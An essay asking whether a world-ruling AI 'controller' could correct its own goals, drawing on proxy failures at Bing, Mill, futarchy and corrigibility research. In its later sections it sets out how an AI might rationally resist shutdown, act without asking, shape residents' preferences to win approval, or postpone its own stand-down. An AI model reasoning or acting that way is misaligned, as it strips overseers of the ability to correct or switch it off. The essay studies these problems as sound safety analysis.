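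*U* appears in both terms. A result can change the controller's estimate of how a policy scores, but no result can count against *U*, because the controller uses *U* to decide whether results are good or bad. If a trial shows that residents are miserable but misery doesn't affect *U*, the controller has no reason to act differently.

Suppose policy A raises residents' measured income by 6 points but reduces something nobody measures, such as privacy or time with their families, by 10. Policy B raises income by 2 points and the unmeasured thing by 3. Residents end up 4 points worse off under A and 5 points better off under B, but a controller that counts only income rates A higher.

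At first the controller does not know which policy raises income more, so it can do no better than choose at random. It then tries A in half of a group of towns and B in the other half, and adopts whichever gives the higher income. The table assumes that a trial in 20 towns measures the difference with a standard error of 4 points, which halves each time the number of towns quadruples.

| Towns in the trial | Chance of adopting A | Controller's expected score | Expected effect on residents |
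|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 84% | 5.4 | −2.6 |
| 80 | 98% | 5.9 | −3.8 |
| 320 | Over 99.9% | 6.0 | −4.0 |

The largest trial is the best choice by the controller's own score, but residents would be better off with the coin. Preregistration and independent statisticians wouldn't help them, because A really does raise income more.

Often the policy that raises income more will also be better overall, and a bigger trial then helps everyone. But a controller that searches thousands of policies for the one that raises measured income most will tend to pick one that also harms things it doesn't measure.

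### When a deeper goal exposes the mistake

The controller can do better if income is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wants. Suppose it cares about residents' overall welfare, and thinks there is a 10% chance that A and B have the hidden effects just described and a 90% chance that they have none. Without more evidence it should choose A, which has an expected value of 5.0 (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4). A survey that reliably revealed hidden effects would let it switch to B if it found them, which raises the expected value to 5.9 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5), so the survey is worth 0.9 to this controller. A controller that wanted income for its own sake would gain nothing from the survey.

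An experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, exposed a wrong proxy. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in the experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People searched again because they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Two of the executives' main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success on those measures.

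The team responded by working out which part of the query count it wanted to increase. Monthly queries are the product of three numbers:

users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after half an hour of inactivity. The number of users can't distinguish the two versions in a trial, because the experimenters decide how many users see each. Searches per session should usually fall, as long as people find what they came for. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied users come back more often, and the team made it a key part of the score for experiments. The team also wanted to raise revenue only in ways that didn't reduce measures of this kind.

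The engineers could not have learned to do this from the trial alone. They knew that a bug had made the results worse, and they could judge the extra revenue against a deeper goal, the value of a customer over many years. Without such an obvious clue, the correction can take longer. glinden (2012), a blogger who had worked at Amazon, recalled that pop-up advertisements won the company's tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

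A company can also treat very good results as a warning. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the paper, Kohavi describes an alert at Bing that goes off when an experiment earns too much money. It usually means that something has broken, but once the gain was real. A new layout for titles raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming the main measures of users' experience. A controller could set up similar alerts, but it would need other measures to tell a real gain from a disaster.

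Bing also had a competitor. Kohavi and his colleagues compared the bug to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. Google had less reason to worry about losing customers. According to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the law firm Jenner & Block's summary of the American antitrust case, the court noted an internal study that found Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. The court treated this as evidence of monopoly power.

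A single controller would have a much stronger monopoly. People would keep using its courts and paying its taxes however bad both became, so it couldn't detect the problem by counting returning users. It would have to ask residents how they were doing and give them reason to answer honestly.

Each of these corrections relied on a deeper goal than the one that had failed. A final goal can't be corrected this way because there is no deeper goal to judge it by. If Bing's owners had wanted queries for their own sake, they would have had every reason to keep the bug.

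### Voting on values and betting on policies

If experiments can only find means, somebody else could choose the ends. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson describes futarchy, a form of government he designed around this division. Elected representatives define national welfare and measure it afterwards, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. The government adopts a policy if the betting implies that welfare will be higher with it than without it.

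Speculators would have no reason to flatter the government, since they would lose money when they were wrong. But they would bet on the official measure of welfare. If representatives had defined welfare as income, well-informed speculators would back policy A in the example above, and the government would adopt it.

Hanson's answer was to improve the measure. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a longer paper, he argued that it should include everything that contributes substantially to welfare, even things that officials can measure only roughly. He also mentioned Peter McCluskey's suggestion that representatives choose a method for picking test questions about which of two imaginary futures for the country is better. Juries or the legislature would later answer a random sample of these questions, and the official measure would be whichever measure speculators expected to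 match the answers most closely. The suggestion ingeniously treats a definition of welfare as a proxy for people's judgement.

Futarchy can therefore correct its goals through its elections and juries, but a controller could copy the betting and leave those out. The economist Tyler Cowen also doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Voters who had never lived under policy A might not know that they valued what it took away.

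### Can people learn their ends by living?

The formula assumes that the controller has a complete goal before the experiment starts. Some philosophers think people learn which goals are worth having partly by trying to live by them. Mill, who defended "experiments in living" in *On Liberty*, had been the subject of such an experiment.

Mill's father educated him from early childhood in the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure was the only good and that pleasures differed only in amount. *Mill on Ethics & Religion* quotes Mill's later remark that the common description of Benthamites as "a mere reasoning machine" had been largely true of him for two or three years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* describes what he called a mental crisis, which he had at twenty. He asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for happened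 at once, and realised that he wouldn't. Reading Wordsworth gave him a sense of greater human possibilities, and Harriet Taylor, whom he later married, strengthened it. He came to think that some kinds of pleasure were better than others, whatever their amount.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treated Mill's life as an experiment that Bentham's theory failed. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes her 1991 paper, in which she calls it "a valid test of a conception of the good". On her account, such a conception has to give people a self-understanding that they find compelling and that can explain both why they fell into a crisis and how they got out. Bentham's theory offered Mill no remedy for his crisis.

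A defender of Bentham could reply that an overworked twenty-year-old might have broken down under any philosophy, or that Mill learned only that poetry was a better means to pleasure than he had thought. But finding a better means to pleasure doesn't explain why he stopped believing that the amount of pleasure was all that mattered.

Mill could turn against his goal because he had feelings that didn't come from it. When he imagined achieving everything he had learned to want, he felt no joy. A controller that cared only about *U* could imagine a world with the highest possible *U* and find nothing missing.

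The philosopher John Dewey made this kind of learning central to ethics. *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* (Anderson, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) explains that he saw a value judgement as a hypothesis, roughly "try it, you'll like it", which people test by acting on it and seeing whether they value what happens. In one example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Her goal was to reach the lake, but once she knows what that would involve, she no longer wants to.

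Critics object that she gives up the lake only because she already wanted to avoid injury, so her deeper goals haven't changed. Dewey admitted that people always have to take some things they care about for granted while they deliberate, but he replied that they can question those things at another time. He also replied that people often don't know how much they care about one thing compared with another until they face an actual choice.

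This seems right about people, who have many attachments and can use some of them to criticise others. It would apply to a controller only if the controller also had many attachments. If its developers had given it a single complete goal, it could revise its plans at the ditch as well as anyone, but it would have no other attachment to use in criticising the goal.

### Who should pay for moral experiments?

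People who learn about values from their own lives may also teach others. *Moral Experiments*, a draft essay by Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni (2023), recommends taking more moral risks for the sake of learning and gives an example of how much the lessons can be worth. Suppose you can't decide whether animals matter morally. A lifetime as a vegan is worth 1,000,000 either way. A lifetime of eating meat is worth nothing if animals matter and 2,000,000 if they don't. You could toss a coin, or you could give up 100 of that value to attend a class in which you butcher and cook a chicken, after which you would know the answer.

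If the two possibilities are equally likely, tossing the coin is worth 1,000,000 on average. Taking the class is worth 1,499,900, because you then live the right life whichever possibility is true. So even a very expensive class would be worth taking. But somebody who was already certain about animals would have no reason to take it, and neither would a controller that was certain of its goal.

Popper and Hänni argue that moral experiments are a public good. Other people can learn from them for free, so, as with Strumpf's policy trials, there will be too few unless society subsidises them. The essay suggests sponsoring clubs and ideological movements that try things out, and punishing people less harshly when they do wrong during an experiment.

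This is an argument for central funding, and a single controller could provide a lot of it. But the essay also points out that experiments can all share the same flaw, and a controller that chose which movements to fund might give them its own blind spots. It would also have to judge in advance how much people were likely to learn, which Popper and Hänni concede might be hard. They also concede that their formula leaves out one of the main benefits, which is noticing a consideration for the first time. Somebody who has thought only about justice, for example, might come to see that mercy matters. A funding body can't easily set aside money for a consideration it hasn't noticed.

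Mill wanted to tolerate experiments in living as long as they didn't harm other people, but a typical moral experiment, as Popper and Hänni define it, carries a real chance of wronging somebody. People can avoid a friend who experiments with brutal honesty, but they could not avoid a controller that experimented with its criminal law.

### Is variety a goal or a way of finding goals?

A controller might fund many ways of life because it valued variety, without expecting to learn anything from them. MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes that variety is part of what makes a future good. On this theory, the value of a life depends on how well it goes and on how many similar lives already exist. A second copy of an excellent life adds almost as much as the first, but further copies add less and less. If only total welfare matters, the best future might consist of a single excellent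 life copied trillions of times, and MacAskill wanted to avoid that conclusion.

The Cosmos Institute trains technologists to build AI for human flourishing. Its essay *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. Following Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living differently. MacAskill's theory needs a fixed map of how similar any two kinds of experience are, and he draws the map to fit moral intuitions that he and his collaborators already have. Anyone who ranks possible futures this way has to guess what people will come to value, and the people who could correct the guess haven't been born.

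The disagreement is smaller than the essay suggests, since variety could be good in itself and also help people learn. When a reader asked whether the essay was against theorising, the Cosmos Institute replied that it objected to putting preferences into a formula and presenting the output as a derived result. It credited MacAskill with being open about his choices. Mill would also have recognised MacAskill's approach, which was to imagine a future that maximised total welfare, dislike it, and look for a better theory.

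The criticism is more serious for a controller. One that maximised MacAskill's measure would fill its towns with different kinds of life, perhaps more kinds than free people would choose. MacAskill suggests that people who each want the best life might all converge on the same one, and would have to coordinate to keep some variety. Visitors might take the result for Mill's ideal society, but the controller would give a town no credit for discovering something valuable that wasn't on the map.

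### Would residents know what they had lost?

To correct its goal, a controller could ask the residents. But people often come to like what they have, which philosophers call adaptive preference. If residents under policy A forget what privacy was like, they may say they are content.

Suppose the controller surveys residents after five years and adds what they report to the income figures. If people have by then stopped noticing four-fifths of any gain or loss in the unmeasured thing, they will report A's loss of 10 as 2 and B's gain of 3 as 0.6. A then scores 4 and B scores 2.6, so the controller still picks A, and this time the residents appear to approve.

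People also adapt in harmless ways. They may dread a change, get used to it, and correctly conclude that they were wrong to mind. Satisfaction scores look the same whether the adaptation is harmless or harmful. Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had known both, so a controller could learn more by letting volunteers live in one kind of town and then the other. That would work for housing rules or privacy, but not for a loss that every town shared, and after a few generations nobody would remember living without a controller.

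An experimenter can also produce the approval deliberately. In the early nineteenth century Robert Owen, a manufacturer who later became a famous socialist, ran the mill village of New Lanark in Scotland as what he called an experiment. He housed and educated his workers because he thought it would make them more productive, better behaved and kinder to one another. The village was very profitable, and Owen concluded that his principles held for "all times, persons, and circumstances". Schliesser points out that the villagers were taught those principles at school from a very early age, and that Owen expected the villagers to adopt them as their own. Because the experiment had produced their agreement, that agreement was a poor test of whether he was right.

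However, Mill's education was at least as thorough, and he still rejected Bentham. The controller could argue from his example that nobody needs rival governments to learn about values, since Mill had his crisis under one government and no foreign state was involved. A world government could let a hundred communities live by their own ideas of a good life for two generations, without interfering, and listen to what they said.

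This reply is strong, and a tolerant controller might host more ways of living than many countries do now. But listening would help only if the controller let what it heard count against its goal. If a community reported that growth had not been worth the loss of privacy, a controller that cared only about growth would treat the report only as information about morale. A controller could instead aim for whatever residents would endorse after trying the alternatives. It would then learn from them, though it would still have to decide how to settle disagreements and whose changes of mind to count.

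### Do rival governments do better?

Each rival government is stuck with its own goals in much the same way. A government that cares only about income will choose policy A, and more trials will make it more certain of that choice, whether or not other governments exist.

But with many governments, one may care about something that the others ignore. Suppose each of twenty governments independently has a 90% chance of overlooking whatever policy A damages. There is then an 88% chance that at least one notices. It will choose B, and people in the other countries can see how its residents live. Somebody then knows about the damage A does and has a reason to publicise it, although this doesn't prove that anybody's goal is wrong.

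But the twenty governments may not be independent, and competition can make their goals more alike. Governments competing for the same companies will watch the same tax revenues. They may also share unquestioned assumptions, and slavery is a terrible example. According to The University Record, people across the world considered it legal and moral three hundred years ago. The historian Christopher Brown argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that no moral campaign against slavery lasted or succeeded before the British abolitionist movement of the 1700s, although some people questioned it and enslaved people sometimes revolted. By then, rival states had been watching and copying one another for thousands of years.

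The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an account of a lecture by Anderson, mentions Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without scruples. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

Conflict between governments may still have helped the abolitionists get started. In Asterisk's *making sense of moral change*, Brown explains that the British campaign took shape in the late 1780s because the American Revolution and its aftermath had changed people's political and moral values. In 1775 the English writer Samuel Johnson asked why the colonists' loudest demands for liberty came from slave-drivers. It's easier to spot hypocrisy in an opponent, but the same charge applied to Britain.

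Governments then disagreed with the people they had freed about what emancipation was for. In May 1833 the British colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment", according to Readex, a publisher of historical archives. The law freed 800,000 people the following year, though most had to keep working for their former owners for several years. Many people in Britain judged the experiment by whether the colonies kept producing sugar. Jamaica produced less, partly because many freed people preferred to farm small plots of their own. The experiment therefore failed there by that measure, although it succeeded if the goal was to let people decide how to live.

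In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She argues that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results. In all three countries, freed people disputed what free labour should mean, and they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. This is evidence that the people living through an experiment can correct its goal, even without a rival government to speak for them.

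Besides giving their opinions, freed people in Jamaica could leave the sugar estates, and those in Haiti had defeated the French army. A controller that nobody could resist or escape could hear the same complaints and still judge its success by sugar output, unless it was unsure of its own goals or still faced some form of outer selection.

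## What else could correct a controller's mistaken goals?

A controller that is certain of its final goal can't learn from its experiments that the goal is wrong. Its developers could instead leave it unsure what people want, so that it would treat people's objections as evidence of what they want. Alternatively, something outside the controller could remove it when it goes wrong, as bankruptcy removes a badly run company.

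### A controller that asks before it acts

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot as players in a game with a shared goal, which is to achieve what the person wants. At the start, only the person knows what that is. The robot has to infer it from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

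The same researchers, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then asked whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits. The person then allows the action or switches the robot off. Someone who knows *U* and chooses sensibly will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so deferring is worth

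E[max(*U*, 0)]

Acting or stopping on its own judgement is worth

max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks *U* might be. Deferring is never worth less, for the same reason that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose a controller is considering imposing a housing law on every town. It believes the law has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to residents and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Imposing the law is worth −2 on average, so a controller deciding alone would drop it and get 0. If it asks residents first and they know the answer, it can impose the law only when the law is good, which is worth 6 on average. But if the controller is certain that the law is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it asks or not. Any drawback to asking, even a day's delay, is then enough to make it act without asking.

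Residents will sometimes be wrong, and a confident controller will tolerate few mistakes. The last column of the table shows how often residents could give the wrong answer, in either direction, before the controller would do better by deciding alone.

| Controller's confidence that the law is good | Value of deciding alone | Value of deferring if residents are always right | Error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile |
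|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a very capable controller might come to see all its residents as no more fit to switch it off than a toddler is.

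*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small doubt about people's answers can be enough for an AI to act without asking them. In one example, an AI assistant is 90% sure that its user will like an expensive hotel. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the answer misrepresents what the user wants, the assistant will book without asking. People lie to others and to themselves about what they want, so the chance could easily be higher than that.

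An assistant with sensible beliefs arguably should overrule an answer that is probably mistaken, but one with strange beliefs will overrule answers just as readily. The off-switch game was supposed to spare developers from specifying people's goals exactly. Neth points out that they would now have to get the machine's starting beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

A machine may also have good reason to overrule people who make no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases in which each side knows something that the other doesn't. In one example, the user knows which operating system a computer runs, and the assistant knows which systems its code works on. Even if the user is rational, the best plan for the two of them can involve the assistant sometimes acting without waiting for permission. A controller with the results of a thousand trials would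 usually know things that residents didn't.

### What if the right goal isn't on the list?

Being unsure about its goals helps a controller only if its list of possible goals includes the right one. A controller that follows the rules of probability multiplies each goal's starting probability by how well that goal fits the evidence, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the list contains income, health and safety but not privacy. If residents protest against a law that lets officials read their letters, the controller will conclude that they are worried about their health or safety.

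A programming error can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagined a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its code, which would make it value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both numbers are higher than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action even if the person orders it to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from all the others.

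A switch that the robot has to obey makes the game worth 0.9 to the person. But the disaster returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works.

Even a goal that is on the list may be out of reach. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side. The other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot starts with a belief *b* that the person wants the right shape, and sees the person place a block at the side, its belief rises to

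2*b*/(1 + *b*)

If *b* is below one third, the new belief is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever move the person makes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate message. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown it by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The robot then identifies the right shape whatever it believed at the start, unless it had ruled that shape out. A controller could read votes and protests in the same way. But the person and the robot in the game share a goal, whereas residents who disagree with one another would have reason to exaggerate.

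*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warned that a robot too unsure of its goals would defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to help anyone. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues largely answered this concern for one kind of task in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the players wanted. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house. When the assistant built walls too high and a person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Real players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

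But those goals are all arrangements of blocks, so the list of possible goals always included the right one. Nobody has a similar list of everything that might make a society good.

### Can the controller trust answers it has shaped?

In the housing example, deferring was worth 6 because there was a 40% chance that residents would reject the law. If the controller could persuade them to like the law, and counted what they wanted afterwards, deferring would be worth 10. The controller would therefore gain from any campaign of persuasion whose drawbacks came to less than 4. A controller that ignored residents would have less reason to change their minds.

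The controller might also change people's preferences or beliefs by accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems that deal with people will affect those people's preferences, whether or not anybody intends it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result. In records of real chatbot conversations, users' messages became less varied after new GPT models were released, and the drop lasted. That fits the hypothesis, though a new model may also attract different users or different requests.

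A controller could promise to consider only what residents wanted before it began to influence them. But it would then have to ignore anything they learned from living under a new law, including that they had been wrong to want it.

### When the controller has learned enough

The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose a controller has narrowed down people's goal to two equally likely possibilities when they try to switch it off. If it acts on one of them, it will achieve a value of 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 50. If it lets people switch it off, they will achieve 70, because they know their own goal but are less capable. On these numbers, it should let them switch it off.

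But the controller can also refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal, which is worth 100. It can see this from the start, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure.

If the controller learns people's goal, they get the 100 too. But its method of learning may be flawed. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks people about the colour because it is unsure, and once it has the answer, it has no further use for them.

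In the post, Russell also replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research organisation, MIRI, had raised the objection. Russell said that this AI had been certain from the start that people wanted paperclips, and that nobody should build an AI with such beliefs. He also argued that an AI unsure whether people would allow its plan should always announce it first, even if the plan was only to keep watching. He saw no problem if watching was guaranteed to be harmless. He added that if the AI's list of possible goals omitted people's true goal but included one that gave them 99.9% of the value, they would probably still do far better than they could on their own.

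Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop listening when it expected no more useful evidence, which might be long before it was certain. He thought every learning rule anyone knows how to write would settle on something far from human values. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, which is different from one that people could correct.

Astral Codex Ten concluded that they disagreed mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nobody could fix. That seems quite possible for a single controller. Two goals can match on nearly every policy and still differ on which is best, so a goal that looks almost right may not deliver 99.9% of the value. It also isn't harmless for the controller to keep watching while it rules the world.

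Some newer proposals therefore don't make deference depend on uncertainty, so that an AI would have no reason to stop deferring once it had finished learning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as an AI that lets people switch it off, doesn't provoke them to, and otherwise does its job. Simply rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't work because, as Carey showed, it may then switch itself off when nothing is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference a separate goal that outranks the AI's task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to construct goals that an AI lets people update.

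Whether an AI's openness to correction helps depends on whom it defers to. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that people could use this openness to change a beneficial goal into one that serves "limited private interests", and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to prevent this. But a single controller would have final authority over any such body. If the controller is a small group of people directing an AI, a perfectly obedient AI will correct its own departures from what the group wants, but not the group's mistakes.

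### A crude test that the planner can't rewrite

Companies compete in markets, but inside each one managers plan and give orders, much as in a command economy. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains this arrangement as learning on two levels. At the inner level, managers learn quickly and cleverly, but they pursue stand-ins such as the number of daily users, which may be the wrong goals. The outer level is a slow, crude test, such as bankruptcy, which managers can't redefine. Most of the learning happens at the inner level, and the outer test eventually removes managers whose aims have drifted too far from what customers will pay for.

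In one of the essay's examples, researchers at DeepMind trained AI agents to play capture the flag in teams. An agent learned quickly from the points it earned during a match, but it could earn many points and still lose. So the researchers also compared a population of 30 agents by how many matches they won, and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which inherited the stronger agents' ways of valuing events in the game. This selection could correct the agents' goals, which their own learning could not.

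In a government, the inner level would be its officials, statistics and policy pilots, and the outer test would be conquest, revolution, financial collapse or mass emigration. A government that cared only about steel production could meet its own targets for years while its people went hungry. If they were hungry enough, they might eventually leave, or the government might lose a war, even if nobody understood what was wrong with its goals.

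### How well does the outer test work?

Branwen gives several reasons to doubt that evolution works well on companies, cultures or governments. Evolution requires things that vary, face selection and copy themselves, and companies can't copy themselves. A successful company that starts a new one can't pass on whatever made it successful, and may itself lose this as it grows. Cultures are even less suited to evolution, because large ones rarely die out, many last for millennia, and their survival has little to do with whether most of their practices work. Governments have much the same problem. They can copy one another's laws, but American states often choose which ones to copy along party lines, and nobody can copy a whole civil service.

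Failure also provides very little information. A company makes millions or billions of decisions, and bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no result for all of them. The company might have failed because it hired the wrong accountant or was just unlucky. Governments fail less often than companies. If each of 200 countries had a 1% chance of collapsing in a given decade, the full record of which ones survived that decade would contain about 16 bits of information, as much as the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions with even odds. A controller could learn more than that from a few good trials.

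Removing bad goals this way would take a very long time. Suppose half of all governments have a bad goal that doubles their risk of collapse, from 1% to 2% a decade, and that whenever a government collapses, its replacement takes its goal from a survivor. After a century, about 47.5% of governments would still have the bad goal.

The test might work faster among governments run by AI. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that companies staffed entirely by AI could copy their best workers, teams and managers exactly, and so could evolve in a way human companies can't. The essay puts only 25% confidence in its overall picture, and predicts that such companies would still need markets to keep their planning realistic. Rival AI governments that could copy themselves might also evolve quickly, but towards whatever helped them survive.

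What helps a government survive may be bad for the people it governs. In the earlier example, policy A raised income more than policy B but left residents worse off. If income pays for armies and residents can't leave, governments that choose A will outlast those that choose B. Outer selection then produces the same mistake as a controller that counts only income.

Branwen uses the Soviet Union as an example of an economy without the outer test, since its factories had little to fear from bankruptcy. But the Soviet state itself still had rivals. Its policies contributed to a famine that killed millions of people in 1932–33, yet it helped win the Second World War and lasted until 1991. If outer selection removed the state for its treatment of its people, that took almost sixty years.

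Competition tests governments faster and less harmfully where people can leave or vote. An election can remove a government every few years without killing anyone, and voters can consider anything they care about. American voters seem to judge governors partly on taxes, a narrow measure, but one closer to welfare than military strength is. So the most useful outside tests mostly depend on protecting people's freedom to choose, which unrestrained rivalry doesn't guarantee.

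### What would a single controller lose?

Even a weak test may matter if nothing else can reveal a mistaken goal. A single controller would have no rival to conquer it, no foreign lender to refuse it money and no other country for its residents to flee to. It could still collapse, but no working government would exist elsewhere to take over or learn from the disaster.

The controller could try to build a substitute for competition between governments. It might replace the administrators of its worst-performing towns with copies of the administrators of its best, but the controller itself would decide which towns were worst. It might promise to stand down if residents' health fell below some level, but it could change the level or postpone standing down.

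Branwen's essay describes a discouraging parallel in the work of Paul Brand, a doctor who gave patients who couldn't feel pain gloves and socks that warned them of heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the device was changed to give electric shocks, some patients switched it off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Ordinary pain protects people partly because they can't turn it off.

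### A refuge and a visible alternative

Rival governments can also help correct one another's goals without anyone being conquered or going bankrupt. They can shelter one another's critics and show that people live under other arrangements.

Leon Trotsky's 1932 criticism of Soviet planning is an example of the first. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he wrote that only an all-knowing mind could plan an economy in advance "down to the last button for a vest". He argued that Soviet officials often imagined they had such a mind, and so felt free to ignore both the market and what he called Soviet democracy. Trotsky was a communist who believed in planning, but he wanted supply and demand to check the plan.

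He wrote this in Turkey, after the Soviet government had expelled him in 1929, and published his attacks in a Russian-language bulletin printed in western Europe. The economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who had also defended a role for markets, stayed in the Soviet Union. The police arrested him in 1930, and the government had him shot in 1938.

Trotsky's exile didn't change Stalin's policies, and a Soviet agent killed him in Mexico in 1940. Although a refuge can't make a government listen to criticism, it can preserve that criticism. Trotsky's argument survived in print where Soviet censors couldn't reach it, and anyone outside the country could compare it with what happened next. If one government had ruled the whole world, he would have had nowhere to publish it.

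Other countries can also supply working examples. Soviet Georgia, for instance, copied Hungary's way of managing farms. Hungary was a Soviet ally and far from independent, but it had its own government. Seeing how their neighbours live may also show residents what they lack.

People beyond the controller's reach would be especially useful to a controller that was unsure of its goals, because they could give answers it had not influenced. But a single controller would have no such people to ask unless it gave up final authority over part of the world.

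## Would local self-rule survive under one controller?

A controller that wouldn't give up authority over any territory could still promise not to use it. In the most generous version of the thousand-town plan, the controller keeps the peace and otherwise leaves communities alone. Each community chooses its own laws and measures of success. This would answer the complaint that a controller judges every town by the same goals. Several writers have enthusiastically described worlds like it.

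### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined people who could create any world they liked, filled with inhabitants who had the same power. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick uses stability as the test of a utopia. Because people want different things, there will be many utopias.

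In Nozick's framework, people form communities, and a central authority stops these communities from attacking one another and protects everyone's right to leave. A community may share all its property or restrict what its members read, as long as nobody has to join.

Nozick contrasted two ways of finding a good society. With a design device, people work out what the best society would be and then build it, which he compared to cavemen sitting down to plan the best society for all time. With a filter device, people start with many candidates and eliminate most of them. Filters suit people who don't know exactly what they want, because it is easier to reject a bad society than to describe a perfect one. The candidates also improve as founders learn from the communities that last, and people can retry a rejected idea when conditions change. Nozick thought that real communities had to try the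 ideas and that computer simulations were not enough.

The controller's original plan was also a filter, since the controller would try a thousand sets of rules and discard most of them. In Nozick's framework, residents do the discarding by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls the framework a discovery procedure and compares it to Mill's experiments in living, with a market in communities added.

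Nozick accepted that a government might get more experiments by taxing people who never tried anything new than by leaving them alone, but he wanted people to be free to stagnate. He also set aside the problem of controlling a central authority strong enough to protect the framework, because he had nothing to add to what others had written about federations and the separation of powers. That problem has to be addressed if there is a single controller.

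### A world government that guarantees exit

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes this central authority's job in more detail. In the story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and people trying to lose weight start communities with their own rules. A united government, UniGov, bans war between them and stops any community from harming the others, for example through excessive carbon emissions. It also prevents communities from broadcasting to those that don't want to listen.

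UniGov's most important job is to protect people's ability to leave their communities. Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another community. If a community tries to stop someone from leaving, UniGov destroys it. Every child has to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them.

This is a better guarantee of movement than any government offers today, but it gives UniGov a lot of influence. Somebody at UniGov decides what goes into the class, and the list of destinations always starts with UniGov's own capital.

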